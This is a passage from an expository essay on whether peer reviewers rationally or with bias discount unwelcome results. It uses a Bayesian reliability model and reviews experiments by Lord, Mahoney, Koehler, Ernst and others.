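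$$P(H \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{h\,[r + (1-r)a]}{rh + (1-r)a}$$

With the original reliability of 80%, the referee's belief in the study's finding rises to 32%. With the downgraded reliability of 29%, it rises only to 9%, because the Bayes factor has fallen from 9 to 1.8. The referee has double-counted the surprising result, using it once to downgrade the study and again to dismiss the result because of the downgrade. Each round of this feels like a sensible response to weak evidence, but a second round lowers the reliability to 4% and the belief to 5.4%, so the study has almost no effect.

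The mistake lies in treating the revised reliability as if it were still independent of the hypothesis. As Merdes and colleagues explain, the two are independent before the report but not after it. Once the study has said "yes", the hypothesis must be true if the study is reliable, and has its old probability of 5% if the study is unreliable. The right way to use the revised figure is to average over those two possibilities:

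$$0.29 \times 1 + 0.71 \times 0.05 \approx 0.32$$

The referee already had this answer. The lower reliability also follows from the same calculation, so it gives no reason for a further reduction.

In *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, the economists Hsiaw and Cheng describe the same error in how people treat experts. In what they call pre-screening, people first use what an expert says to judge the expert's credibility, then use that judgment to decide how much to believe what the expert said. They argue that this is why people who disagree about the climate, the economy or medicine so often also disagree about which experts to trust.

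A referee and an editor can together count the same result twice, even if neither makes a mistake alone. The referee honestly reports that the study is probably unreliable, after taking the result into account. The editor, who also finds the result implausible, treats the low rating as independent evidence about the method and discounts the result again. If both initially gave the finding a 5% chance of being true, the editor ends up at 9% when the evidence supports 32%. To prevent this, the referee could report how reliable the study seemed before the result came in, which is 80%, and leave the editor to take the result into account. Or the referee could report 29% and explain that the rating is low because of the result.

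### The death-penalty experiment

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the best-known experiment on this subject. The experimenters surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 48 with strong views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies. One compared murder rates in neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, and the other compared rates within states before and after they introduced it. For half the students, the comparison of neighbours found that the death penalty deters murder and the before-and-after comparison found that it doesn't. The experimenters swapped the findings for the other half, so that neither conclusion had the better method overall.

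The students first saw only a study's result. Then they read about its method, along with criticisms and the researchers' replies, and rated from −8 to 8 how well the researchers had conducted it. Supporters of the death penalty gave the study that found deterrence an average of 1.5 and the other −1.6. Opponents gave the same two studies −2.1 and −0.3. After reading both studies, supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become more opposed.

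Lord and colleagues thought the students' main fault, their "sin," was "their readiness to use evidence to bolster the very theory or belief" that had shaped their reading of it, rather than their higher ratings of congenial studies. This comes very close to accusing them of double counting, and the reliability model shows how much double counting could distort a student's beliefs. Suppose a student is 95% sure that the death penalty does not deter murder, and reads two equally good studies with opposite results. The studies should cancel out and leave the student at 95%. But if the student first adjusts the reliability of the unwelcome study to 29% and of the welcome one to 88%, and then uses those figures to weigh the results, the unwelcome study has a Bayes factor of 1.8 and the welcome one a factor of about 16. The student ends up more than 99% sure. The same two studies would make a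 student on the other side more certain of the opposite.

When students had seen only the results, both groups said they had moved in the direction of each study. But after opponents of the death penalty read the details and criticisms of the study that found deterrence, they said it had made them *more* opposed, by 0.9 points on average. This shift is hard to excuse on Bovens and Hartmann's model, in which even a worthless study should leave belief unchanged.

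The students' views may not really have moved apart, however. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), by Guess and Coppock, repeated the procedure with 118 people online and got much the same results, including the reported movement in opposite directions. But Guess and Coppock point out that everyone in the 1979 experiment read the same mixed evidence, so there was no control group. When they randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for and against, people on both sides moved towards the evidence they had read. Earlier replications that measured attitudes before and after, instead of asking people how much they had changed, found no polarization. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, by Kuhn and Lao (1996), concluded that genuine polarization happens but is infrequent. MacCoun also judged the evidence for polarization weak, but found strong evidence that people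 rate studies higher when they agree with the results.

Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, go further and argue that polarization is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence. If so, the students' views might have moved apart without double counting. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of irrationality than it is reputed to be. The difference in ratings is the result that has held up best, and at least some of it can be justified under the reliability model.

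### Whether people revise their trust this way

In the model, the referee judges a source by whether its claims fit what the referee already believes. Merdes and colleagues call this expectation-based updating, in contrast to outcome-based updating, which means judging a source by whether its claims later prove true. A manufacturer can check a pregnancy test by waiting to see who turns out to be pregnant, but a referee with a new manuscript usually has only expectations to judge by.

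Collins and colleagues tested whether ordinary people use expectation in this way. In one experiment, 131 people rated someone's reliability from 0 to 10, read a claim by that person, and then rated them again. For example, Michael, a clinical nurse specialist, recommended either plenty to drink or valium as one of the best remedies for a severe cough. In other versions, Michael was a drug addict. Ratings rose by about 0.5 points after an expected claim and fell by 1.1 after an unexpected one. In a repeat with 79 people, ratings rose by a similar amount after expected claims but fell by only 0.2 after unexpected ones, too small a change to distinguish from none.

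The claims themselves may explain the weaker result. In companion experiments, participants rated how convincing the claims were instead of judging the people making them. The unexpected claims averaged 3.0 out of 10 in the first group and 4.3 in the second. If unreliable sources are right about half the time, the model predicts a large drop in trust only for claims that seem quite improbable, and the second group didn't find these claims that improbable. This comparison is rough, because a rating of how convincing a claim seems isn't exactly a probability.

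The companion experiments also gave some support to Olsson's model. People believed a claim less after hearing it from an unreliable source, by 0.7 points in the first sample and 1.7 in the second. This looks like anti-reliability, but people may have been responding to the source's motive, which is obvious when a drug addict recommends valium.

In a final experiment, 416 people judged speakers' claims without any mention of reliability. They read that a speaker, such as Michael, had made an expected or an unexpected claim, and then that he had said something neutral, such as a remark about a new heart medicine. They found the neutral claim more convincing by 0.6 points if the earlier claim had been expected. People seem to make this kind of inference without prompting. But the experiments tested only the direction in which people adjust their trust, not whether they adjust it by the right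 amount or count the surprise twice when they go on to judge the surprising claim itself.

### Flaws that the referee can check

Michael's listeners had only his word, but a referee can see from the manuscript how many people took part and whether the researchers assigned them to groups at random. Collins and colleagues note that information about a source is not obviously relevant when the recipient can check all the facts. The argument from reliability therefore applies only to flaws the manuscript doesn't reveal, such as a coding error.

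Suppose the 20% chance that a study is unreliable consists of a 10% chance of a design flaw, visible to anyone who reads the method section, and a 10% chance of a hidden flaw. If the referee reads the method section and finds the design sound, the probability that the study is reliable rises from 80% to 89%. A contrary result then lowers it to 44%, compared with 29% if the referee had not checked the design. The remaining 56% chance that the study is unreliable comes entirely from hidden flaws, because the referee has already ruled out a design flaw and the result can't make one more likely.

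A suspicious referee can ask for the data and the analysis code. If checking them rules out half of the possible hidden flaws, the reliability after the contrary result rises to 62%, and belief in the hypothesis becomes 63%. A surprising result can also be a good reason to reread the method section more carefully, since a second reading may turn up a real flaw that the first missed. But that flaw would have been just as serious in a study with the expected result.

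The referee may therefore write that the result is surprising enough to suggest an undetected error, and lower the study's overall rating accordingly. The model does not justify calling the sample too small if the referee would have accepted the same sample for a welcome result. Some students in the death-penalty experiment did something similar. When the comparison of neighbouring states found that the death penalty deters murder, one supporter of the penalty praised the researchers for studying "a carefully selected group of states". When a study with the same design found the opposite, another supporter complained of "too many flaws in the picking of the states".

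## What experiments found referees doing

The people who read about the death penalty or Michael's cough remedies were students and volunteers, and none of them was deciding what a journal should print. Experiments on working referees are rarer because they are hard to arrange. The overview *The present and future of peer review* explains that the most rigorous trials need journals to assign real submissions at random to different kinds of review. Getting everyone's consent is difficult, the journals that agree may not be typical, and people may behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. To get around these problems, a few researchers have invented a study and sent it to referees who thought it was real.

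In the simplest design, researchers give two groups of referees the same introduction and method but different results. If they assign the versions at random, a large enough gap between the groups' marks for method must come from the results, since nothing else differs. The gap measures how much referees discount a contrary result, but it doesn't establish how much they should.

### Mahoney's five manuscripts

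Mahoney took 75 names from the 1974 list of guest referees for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which energetically promoted behaviourist methods. He invited these referees to review a short report for a book on current issues in behaviour modification, using the journal's criteria. One of its associate editors had already confirmed that the report's introduction and method met the journal's standards.

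The invented experiment had three groups of preschool children. For four weeks, one group won toys for solving more wooden puzzles, another had the puzzles without prizes, and the third had no puzzles. After a six-week break, all the children could play with puzzles or books for another four weeks, without prizes. If rewards undermine interest, the children who had won toys should play with the puzzles less in this second period than the children who had puzzles without prizes in the first.

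Mahoney randomly assigned 15 referees to each of five versions. The results supported the behaviourists in one version and contradicted them in another. A third version stopped after the method section, with a note that the rest was still in preparation. The last two had deliberately ambiguous results, in which one group of children did more puzzles overall but was losing interest. For about half of these referees, this was the group that had won toys, and for the rest it was the group that had puzzles but no prizes. One of the two versions had a discussion claiming that rewards do no harm, and the other had a discussion claiming that they do.

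Mahoney received 67 reviews. He scored each rating as 0 for poor, 2 for marginal, 4 for adequate or 6 for good. He scored each recommendation as 0 for rejection, 2 for major revisions, 4 for minor revisions or 6 for acceptance.

| | Supportive results | Contrary results | No results | Mixed results, supportive discussion | Mixed results, contrary discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referees | 12 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 14 |
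| Relevance of topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Method | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Presentation of data | 4.3 | 2.6 | – | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Noticed an error | 25% | 71% | 36% | 54% | 29% |

Referees rated the same method slightly better than adequate when the results supported behaviourism and slightly better than marginal when they didn't. Their average recommendation dropped from between minor and major revisions to a little worse than major revisions. Only their ratings of the topic's relevance hardly changed, so an unwelcome result didn't lead them to consider the question unimportant.

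The referees who saw no results provide a rough baseline. They rated the method 3.4 on average, about halfway between the other two groups, which suggests that supportive results raised the rating about as much as contrary results lowered it. But referees were about as willing to publish the paper without results (3.4) as with supportive ones (3.2), so nearly the whole gap in recommendations was a penalty for the contrary result. The groups were so small that neither the rise nor the fall in the method ratings can be distinguished from chance.

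The baseline was also odd, because referees had to judge half a paper. Several complained about this, and some recommended publication on the assumption that the missing parts would be as good as the parts they had read. One wrote that the only result worth publishing would be a deterioration among the rewarded children, which is the result that the other behaviourists were marking down.

Papers with mixed results did worst, and it made no significant difference which side their discussion took. So these referees did not accept a paper just because its discussion favoured their view. One referee's strong belief even counted against a paper that agreed with it. After reading the supportive discussion, this referee objected that the idea of rewards doing harm was too flimsy to deserve such an elaborate test.

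### Contrary results and null results

Mahoney called the two clear-cut versions "positive" and "negative", which is easy to misunderstand. Researchers usually call a result positive when they find an effect and negative, or null, when they don't. Journals have a reputation for preferring positive results, so if Mahoney's negative version had reported no effect, the referees might have disliked it for that reason alone.

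Both versions reported a clear effect. The two curves were swapped between versions but stayed equally far apart, so rewards increased interest in one version and reduced it in the other. A dislike of null results therefore can't explain why the second version scored lower.

Referees' preference for positive results may be weaker than people think. Discover reported an experiment by Malte Elson, Markus Huff and Sonja Utz, who organised a conference in 2015 and used its peer review to test whether referees favour statistically significant findings. They found a slight preference.

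*Nudging accurate scientific communication* (2023) separated the two preferences. Participants compared experiments that varied in method and in whether the result was positive, and rated their belief in the hypothesis from −2 to 2. Those who thought the hypothesis equally likely to be true or false still preferred a positive result, by 0.37 points. Their preference for a large sample was about as strong (0.34), and their preference for a randomised design was somewhat weaker (0.25).

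Each extra point of belief in the hypothesis added 0.29 to the preference for a positive result. That preference was 0.95 among the firmest believers and −0.21 among the firmest disbelievers, who therefore preferred the study that found nothing. People seem to like positive results in general and also results they expected, and for a firm enough disbeliever the second preference outweighs the first. An experiment that compares an expected positive result with an unexpected null one mixes the two preferences, which Mahoney's experiment did not do.

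### How much weight Mahoney's numbers can bear

The groups had 12 and 14 referees, and the difference in their ratings for method only just reached statistical significance. The confidence interval in Mahoney's table, 0.34 to 3.78, makes the difference look more certain than it is, because it is centred on the test statistic (2.06) instead of the actual difference between the averages (1.8). The other intervals in the table contain the same error. Centred correctly, this one runs from about 0.1 to 3.5 points on a 6-point scale, so the true effect could be trivial or huge.

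Presentation, contribution and recommendation also showed significant gaps, but these aren't independent evidence, because the same 26 people were rating the same paper and didn't rate its parts independently. Among referees who read clear-cut results, marks for method and final recommendations had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that either could be predicted perfectly from the other. Mahoney suspected a halo effect, in which a general liking or disliking of a paper affects the rating of every part. He noted that he couldn't tell whether a poor opinion of the method had led to the recommendation to reject, or a wish to reject had led to the low mark for method.

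Mahoney also concluded that referees hardly agreed with one another. He reported an agreement coefficient of 0.03 for method and −0.07 for relevance, where 1 is perfect agreement. When he asked the referees afterwards to guess these figures, they guessed 0.69 and 0.74.

This comparison is less embarrassing for the referees than it looks. Mahoney's other published statistics reproduce his coefficients if each of the five versions counts as a separate paper, so the coefficients measure how far the versions' average ratings differed, compared with how far referees of the same version differed. All five versions had the same method section, so referees who ignored the results would have produced a coefficient near zero, and a high one would have meant that the results swayed them more. The referees presumably thought Mahoney was asking whether they would agree on which papers were good, but his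 experiment had only one paper, in five versions.

The referees still disagreed a great deal, so the average discount is a poor guide to what any particular referee will do. The 14 who read contrary results gave the method an average rating of 2.4, with a standard deviation of 2.4. With that average, a spread that wide is possible only if at least one of them rated the method good and at least one rated it poor. One feared that the paper would mislead "unwary readers", while another would accept it as an exploratory study if the discussion covered alternative explanations.

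The last row of the table concerns an accidental typing mistake in the manuscript. It described eight children divided into groups of three, which is impossible, and in the versions with results, a table showed data for twelve. Only 3 of the 12 referees with supportive results pointed this out, compared with 10 of the 14 with contrary results. MacCoun calls this perhaps the study's most intriguing finding. It suggests that referees read a paper more carefully when they dislike its results, so even their correct criticisms may depend on what the results were.

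But the difference would not have been statistically significant if one more of the 12 had noticed the mistake. The mixed versions showed the opposite pattern. Where the discussion took the behaviourists' side, 7 of 13 referees noticed the mistake, and where it took their critics' side, 4 of 14 did. Across both pairs, 10 of 25 referees noticed it in papers on the behaviourists' side and 14 of 28 in papers against them, which is a small difference. Combining the pairs may be unfair to Mahoney, since a discussion section provokes referees less than a clear result does, and the discussions had no visible effect on the ratings either.

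Better evidence for selective scrutiny comes from an experiment by Edwards and Smith (1996), described by MacCoun, in which people examined evidence more extensively when it was inconsistent with their beliefs. Scientists may do the same with their own work. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites an analysis of published papers in which 96% of the statistical errors favoured the authors' hypotheses. Honest mistakes should go in both directions, but authors are probably more likely to recheck an unwelcome number than a welcome one. Some of the errors may not have been honest.

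The remaining weakness is that Mahoney inferred the referees' beliefs from their connection with the journal instead of asking them. This was reasonable, because behaviourists had almost uniformly denied that rewards do harm, but some of the 75 referees may have had no firm view or may have agreed with the critics. He also had no comparison group of referees from the other side, so the contrary version might have looked worse to any psychologist, whatever they thought of behaviourism.

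### Parapsychologists and sceptics

Koehler, who later wrote the article on DNA evidence, dealt with both problems in two experiments that he published in 1993 as *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*. The subjects of the first were graduate students in the sciences. To avoid having to guess what they believed, Koehler made up two issues, so that nobody could have an existing opinion about them, and supplied background information designed to give each student either a weak or a strong belief. The students then judged high- and low-quality research reports, some of which agreed with the belief and some of which didn't.

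In Koehler's experiment, students rated a report more highly when it agreed with their beliefs. Koehler named this the agreement effect, and it was larger among students with strong beliefs. Because the experiment gave the students these beliefs, the effect can't be due to other differences between people who take opposite sides of a real dispute.

The students were not especially harsh on the contrary reports. Koehler proposed that scientists tend to assume a study was done properly when they agree with its conclusion, and that disagreement prompts them to question it. On this account, the difference comes as much from leniency toward studies they agree with as from harshness toward the others, which fits the baseline in Mahoney's ratings for method.

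In his second experiment, Koehler studied scientists with real and opposite convictions. He took their addresses from parapsychological and sceptical organisations and sent each of them a questionnaire and a made-up report of a ganzfeld experiment, the kind of telepathy test that Hyman and Honorton had argued about. In this test, the person trying to receive the message relaxes with halved table-tennis balls over the eyes and steady noise in the ears.

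*Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a post on a blog about parapsychology, describes Koehler's experiment in detail. Koehler varied the quality of the report as well as its result. The good and bad versions differed in how the researchers had randomised the targets, how well they had separated sender and receiver, and whether the judges knew which answer was correct. The scientists answered nine questions on seven-point scales and then wrote comments. Koehler sent the material to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. About 74 of the parapsychologists (38%) and 39 of the sceptics (30%) replied.

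Both camps gave higher ratings to reports that agreed with them. This is considerably better evidence than Mahoney's, because the result that contradicted one camp supported the other. If reports of successful telepathy had simply looked worse, or reports of failure duller, both camps should have marked down the same reports.

In both experiments, the agreement effect was larger for general judgments, such as the overall quality of the method, than for specific ones, such as whether the researchers had randomised adequately. That makes sense, because referees can answer a specific question from the manuscript, but a general one lets them decide how much each strength and weakness should matter. Mahoney's form contained only general questions.

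The best-known detail of the study is that the effect was stronger among the sceptics. MacCoun reports this without qualification and calls it intriguing, noting the sceptics' "hard-nosed" reputation. But the difference between the camps was only marginally significant, with a p-value somewhere below 0.10. If the two camps were equally prone to the effect, a difference this large could turn up by chance in nearly one such study in ten. The 39 sceptics were split among four versions of the report, so only about ten read each one. Fewer than four in ten of the people Koehler wrote to replied, and those with the strongest feelings about telepathy may have been the most likely to do so.

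The written comments make the sceptics look rather better. Most comments from either camp were negative, and overall the good reports did not attract significantly fewer criticisms than the bad ones. But the sceptics were less critical of the good reports than of the bad ones, whereas the parapsychologists criticised both equally. So the sceptics' comments depended more on the quality of the report, even though their marks also depended more on its result. The blog post suggests that when the sceptics gave a good report a low mark, they could not find detailed reasons to justify it. They may also have known what to look for in a telepathy experiment because they had years of practice.

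These scientists might not have defended what they did. MacCoun lists four norms of science that the sociologist Robert Merton described, and notes Koehler's evidence that scientists endorse such norms. Two of the four are disinterestedness, which requires researchers to put their prejudices aside, and organised scepticism, which requires the scientific community to scrutinise new findings strictly. A referee could follow both by being equally strict with all findings, but Koehler's scientists were stricter with some than with others.

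### Changing the topic instead of the result

Other experiments keep the numbers the same and change the topic. In *Bias in the evaluation of psychology studies* (2020), 100 people with a background in psychology each read one of two nearly identical abstracts (summaries of a paper). Half read that the findings came from a parapsychology study and half that they came from neuroscience. The neuroscience group thought the findings were stronger, and the study more valid and reliable, than the parapsychology group did.

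Changing the label changes both the abstract's claim and the field it is associated with. The same numbers are surprising as evidence for telepathy but may be quite ordinary as evidence about the brain. This comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a contrary result from the effect of a field's bad reputation. A referee might think that parapsychologists generally do careless work, and mark the abstract down without reacting to its particular finding.

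The 50 people who read the parapsychology version had also filled in a questionnaire on transcendentalism, which covers beliefs and experiences related to parapsychology, consciousness and the nature of reality. Those with higher scores gave the abstract better ratings. This is closer to what Koehler found, because everybody in the group read the same words under the same label but held different beliefs. Unlike Koehler's graduate students, though, these people already held their beliefs before the study, and someone who is open to telepathy may rate abstracts more generously in general.

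In an earlier experiment, Hergovich, Schott and Burger (2010) had psychologists rate abstracts about astrology and parapsychology. *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion* reports that the ratings depended on both the topic and the conclusion. Varying the conclusion within a topic matters because a low opinion of astrologers can explain low ratings for every astrology paper, but can't by itself explain why the ratings depend on whether the paper supported astrology.

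A much larger trial, in medicine, used referees who thought they were doing their ordinary job. Edzard Ernst and Karl Resch, who studied complementary medicine, and John Garrow, an expert on obesity, wrote a fictitious but methodologically sound report on a trial of an appetite suppressant, as Times Higher Education explained when their study came out. They made two versions, which differed only in whether the treatment was hydroxycitrate, presented as an orthodox drug, or homeopathic sulphur. Ernst writes in *Are Reviewers Biased Against Unconventional Therapies?* that they found 398 reviewers through the Medline database and randomly assigned each one a version.

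About four in ten replied, and 141 forms were usable. The odds of a high rating for importance were three times as great for the orthodox version, but the confidence interval ran from 1.03 to 8.25, and the lower end would mean almost no difference. Opinions of both versions varied widely, as they had among Mahoney's referees. The researchers thought the bias was probably too small to keep good studies of unconventional treatments out of orthodox journals.

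Referees' ratings differed on importance, not method. A referee may consider a homeopathic slimming remedy less important than a drug without doubting that the trial was well run. In Mahoney's experiment, the topic's relevance was the rating that did not differ, but all the referees were judging the same topic.

In *Biased Reviewers?*, Green asked how the trial could be called randomised and controlled when the reviewers were "conditioned beforehand" by knowing that the treatment was unconventional. This objection is mistaken, because randomisation only has to settle who receives which version, and the reviewers' existing attitudes were what the researchers wanted to measure. Green's better questions were what the treatment was and whether there was any rational reason to use it for obesity. Many homeopathic remedies are so dilute that little or none of the original substance is left, so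 the claims about homeopathic sulphur were much less plausible than those about a drug, even though the two versions were otherwise identical.

### Strength of belief and expertise

These results come mostly from people with unusually firm opinions. Mahoney recruited from a campaigning journal, and Koehler from societies that people join because they care about the paranormal. MacCoun reviewed similar experiments, most of them on members of the public. He found that people with extreme attitudes reliably give higher ratings to studies they agree with, but that the effect is difficult to reproduce among people with moderate views. Students with weak beliefs also showed less of this effect in Koehler's first experiment. A referee who only leans towards one answer will probably discount a contrary result much less than Mahoney's behaviourists did.

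The evidence conflicts on whether knowing more about research helps people judge results. Doebel and Hassani (2023), in *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, asked undergraduates and psychological scientists (graduate students and academics) to evaluate hypothetical results that varied in design and strength. Both groups could recognise a weak result in a correlational study, one that only observes which things go together, but only the scientists could recognise one in an experiment. Yet beliefs about the hypothesis influenced the scientists more than the undergraduates.

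*How prior and p-value heuristics are used when interpreting data* surveyed biologists to test two shortcuts that people use when they read a graph. They may see a relationship as stronger because they expected it or because it comes with a small p-value. Both shortcuts were common, but the most experienced biologists relied less on their expectations than inexperienced researchers did. The p-value swayed researchers at every level of experience, to the point that they described an ambiguous graph as showing a strong result.

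These findings may be compatible. The biologists were judging how strong a pattern looked, while the scientists in Doebel and Hassani's study were evaluating findings about hypotheses in their own discipline, where they had years to form opinions. Long experience might make someone read graphs more literally and also hold firmer views about which psychological theories are right. Nobody can tell from these two studies whether an editor should expect a senior or a junior referee to discount contradictory results less.

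It is also unclear how far these findings apply to normal reviewing. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a 2019 lecture, Dorothy Bishop warns that studies of confirmation bias often use artificial tasks and often give poor reasons for calling people's reasoning mistaken. She also discusses Robert Rosenthal's early work on how experimenters' expectations influence their results. Critics later showed that many studies in that area had poor methods, and concluded that the effect was real but smaller and much less common than Rosenthal's work had implied. Researchers still cite Rosenthal more than the critics, which suggests that people who study bias also prefer some results to others.

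Mahoney's experiment is hard to dismiss as artificial, because only 4 of the 57 referees who answered his questionnaire afterwards had been at all suspicious. One referee wrote a review of nearly 2,000 words, and another did a statistical analysis of the invented data by hand.

A similar pattern appears when authors judge referees. At the NeurIPS conference in 2022, researchers asked authors to rate the quality of the reviews their papers had received. *Peer reviews of peer reviews* reports that reviews recommending acceptance scored 1.4 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than reviews recommending rejection. Authors also thought that the favourable reviewers had understood the paper better and supported their comments more fully, although they had nothing to gain from saying so. The verdicts were not assigned at random, so some of the favourable reviews may have been better. Authors also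 have a more personal stake in a verdict on their own work than referees have in whether toys put children off puzzles.

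## How to tell a sound discount from a biased one

Suppose two behaviourists both give a contrary hypothesis a 5% chance of being true and consider 80% of such studies reliable. Each reads a study that supports the hypothesis. One calculates that the study has a 29% chance of being reliable. The other dislikes the result, collects objections until there seem to be enough, and also settles on 29%. An editor who compared their estimates would see no difference. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gives a similar example in which two analysts read the same reports of election irregularities and reach the same conclusion, one by combining the reports honestly with a strong prior and the other by looking for support for a favoured outcome.

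A gap between the ratings of welcome and unwelcome results is therefore not enough to show bias. To tell a rational referee from a biased one, we need to know what they believed beforehand or how they arrived at their rating. Five tests can help, and a referee may pass some of them and fail others.

### Compare the discount with the calculated one

The most direct test is to ask the referee for three probabilities before revealing the results: that the hypothesis is true, that a study like this one is reliable, and that an unreliable study would support the hypothesis anyway. The reliability model then gives the rating the referee should reach after either result. If the last two probabilities are 80% and 50%, the ratings are as follows.

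| Prior for the hypothesis | Reliability if the study supports it | Reliability if the study contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 88% |
| 20% | 62% | 86% |
| 40% | 76% | 83% |

A referee who gave the hypothesis a 20% chance of being true before reading a study that supports it, and then gives the study a 29% chance of being reliable, has discounted it too much. The chance that the study is reliable should fall only to 44% even if every worthless study in the field supports the hypothesis, so the referee can't defend the 29% by replying that nearly all of them do.

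The referee has to give the figures in advance, because someone who picks a prior after seeing the result can justify almost any mark. The marks also have to be probabilities, because nobody can say whether "marginal" is the right distance below "adequate". Even then, a referee can pass this test with a foolish prior, or by reaching the right number for bad reasons, as the second behaviourist did.

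### Check the features that are visible on the page

On the reliability model, a contrary result can't justify a lower mark for something the referee can see in the manuscript, such as the sample size. An experimenter can test for such unjustified marks by giving referees manuscripts that differ only in their results and asking them to rate specific features of the method. An editor with only one review can ask whether each objection would still apply if the results had gone the other way.

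The two results have to be equally clear, as Mahoney's were. A small sample is a more serious weakness in a study that finds no effect, because the study may have missed a real one. A referee can reasonably object to it more in that case.

Failing this test shows that a referee is inconsistent, but not which of the two ratings is wrong. The sample may really be too small, and the referee may have been too lenient with the study that supported their beliefs. Comparing both groups with referees who saw no results helps to show whether referees were too harsh on results they disagreed with or too lenient on results they agreed with.

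### Compare how hard the referee looked for flaws

A review can be biased even when every objection in it is correct, if the referee would not have looked for those flaws in a study with a welcome result. An experimenter can test for this by giving referees two versions of a study, one with a welcome result and one without, and comparing how long they spend on each, how many checks they make, or how often they find a mistake planted in both.

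But looking harder at contrary results can be reasonable. Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, contrasts this habit with the dogmatism in Kripke's puzzle. A dogmatist who consults two equally reliable authorities will believe the first and dismiss the second as misleading, so the dogmatist's opinion may depend on which one happened to come first. Kelly thinks this is plainly unreasonable, because the order in which evidence arrives should make no difference to what it supports. People in experiments on polarization, by contrast, usually pay more attention to contrary evidence than to evidence they like. People are also better at detecting a fallacy when they disbelieve the conclusion, so the flaws they find may well be real.

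The defence of checking contrary results more closely is that a referee's attention is limited and should go where errors are more likely. In the earlier example of 1,000 studies, 100 of the 140 contrary ones were unreliable, compared with 100 of the 860 expected ones, so a contrary study was about six times as likely to be unreliable. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) describes Kelly's claim as one about practical rationality, and a sensible use of time can still leave someone with a distorted view of the evidence.

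Suppose 20 studies address one question. Ten support a referee's belief, ten contradict it, and five in each group are faulty. The referee checks the contradicting studies carefully and finds four of the five faulty ones, but only glances at the supporting studies and finds one of five. Six contradicting studies and nine supporting ones remain, and four of those nine are faulty. Evidence that was evenly balanced now seems to favour the referee's belief.

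The referee can correct for this by remembering which studies got the careful check. Five of the six surviving contrary studies are sound, but only five of the nine welcome ones are, so each surviving contrary study deserves more trust than each welcome one. According to Dorst's *Rational Polarization*, Kelly thinks selective scrutiny can justify growing confidence only in people who don't realise they were being selective. Anyone who does realise it shouldn't be surprised to find flaws only in the studies they checked carefully. If a careful search finds no flaw in a contrary study, they should become less confident in their old belief.

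How a referee responds to a search that finds no flaws is therefore more revealing than how much the referee searched. In the earlier example, checking the data and the code raised the reliability of a contrary study from 44% to 62%. A referee who spends a week on the same checks, finds nothing and leaves the mark unchanged did not treat the search as a test of the study.

### See which way the referee's belief moved

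A referee who is 80% sure of a theory and becomes 88% sure after reading a study that contradicts it has usually reasoned badly. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when such a change is rational.

In the simplest case, two people agree on how probable the data are if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. The data must then move their beliefs in the same direction, however different their priors. But a third factor can affect what the data mean. Two spectators at an unfinished chess game may agree that white is winning but disagree about whether this shows that Smith is the better player, because one thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Smith is playing black.

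Henderson and Gebharter give a similar example from medicine in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*. A test is usually positive in people who have both a disease and high blood sugar, and also in people who have neither. One doctor is 80% sure that the patient has the disease and 80% sure that the patient has high blood sugar. Another doctor is 20% sure of each. After a positive test, the first doctor should be 88% sure of the disease, and the second 8% sure.

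Jern and colleagues use the same idea to explain the death-penalty experiment without assuming bias. A student might be 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, but also 80% sure that most experts think it doesn't. The student assumes that researchers tend to find what they expect, so a study has a 90% chance of finding the truth if the experts are right, but only a 50% chance if they are wrong. A single study that finds no deterrence should lower the student's belief to 67%. One study on each side should instead raise it to 88%, because mixed results are more likely if the experts are wrong. Jern and colleagues don't claim that the students reasoned like this, only that the experiment can't rule it out. If some did, they could have become more certain without double counting.

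To test whether people reason this way, they told 417 volunteers about a patient who had one of four diseases. The diseases fell into two classes that needed different treatments. Two tests then gave contradictory results. Depending on which diseases the tests named, the volunteers should have become more certain about the class, less certain, or neither. Among those reminded that the tests couldn't both be right, 43% became more certain when they should have, compared with 22% when the tests cancelled out. Without the reminder, the most common response among people who should have become more certain was to become less certain. People's beliefs therefore moved in the right direction more often than chance would explain, but many people got it wrong.

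A referee usually has only one manuscript to judge, which makes the test stricter than it would be with reports on both sides. Henderson and Gebharter show, using Bovens and Hartmann's reliability model, that a single report in favour of a hypothesis always raises belief in it, whatever the reader thinks of the hypothesis or the source. One reader may end up trusting the source more and another less, but their beliefs about the hypothesis can't move in opposite directions. Their beliefs can do so when there is one report on each side, if the readers trusted the two sources differently from the start. For example, a reader who is 75% sure of a hypothesis and trusts the supporting source more might become 87% sure, while a reader who is 25% sure and trusts the opposing source more might drop to 20%.

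A referee whose belief grows stronger after reading one contrary study therefore needs to name the extra factor, such as the patient's blood sugar, and to have believed in it before reading the study. Thinking that the study was probably careless isn't enough, because carelessness is only a reason to leave the belief unchanged.

No extra factor can excuse a referee who would become more confident in a belief whatever the result. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who becomes more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin is red, black or green. An experimenter can test for this pattern by randomly giving referees who share a belief either a supporting or a contradicting result. If both groups become more confident in the belief, the referees are making the gambler's mistake.

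### Ask whether the change was predictable

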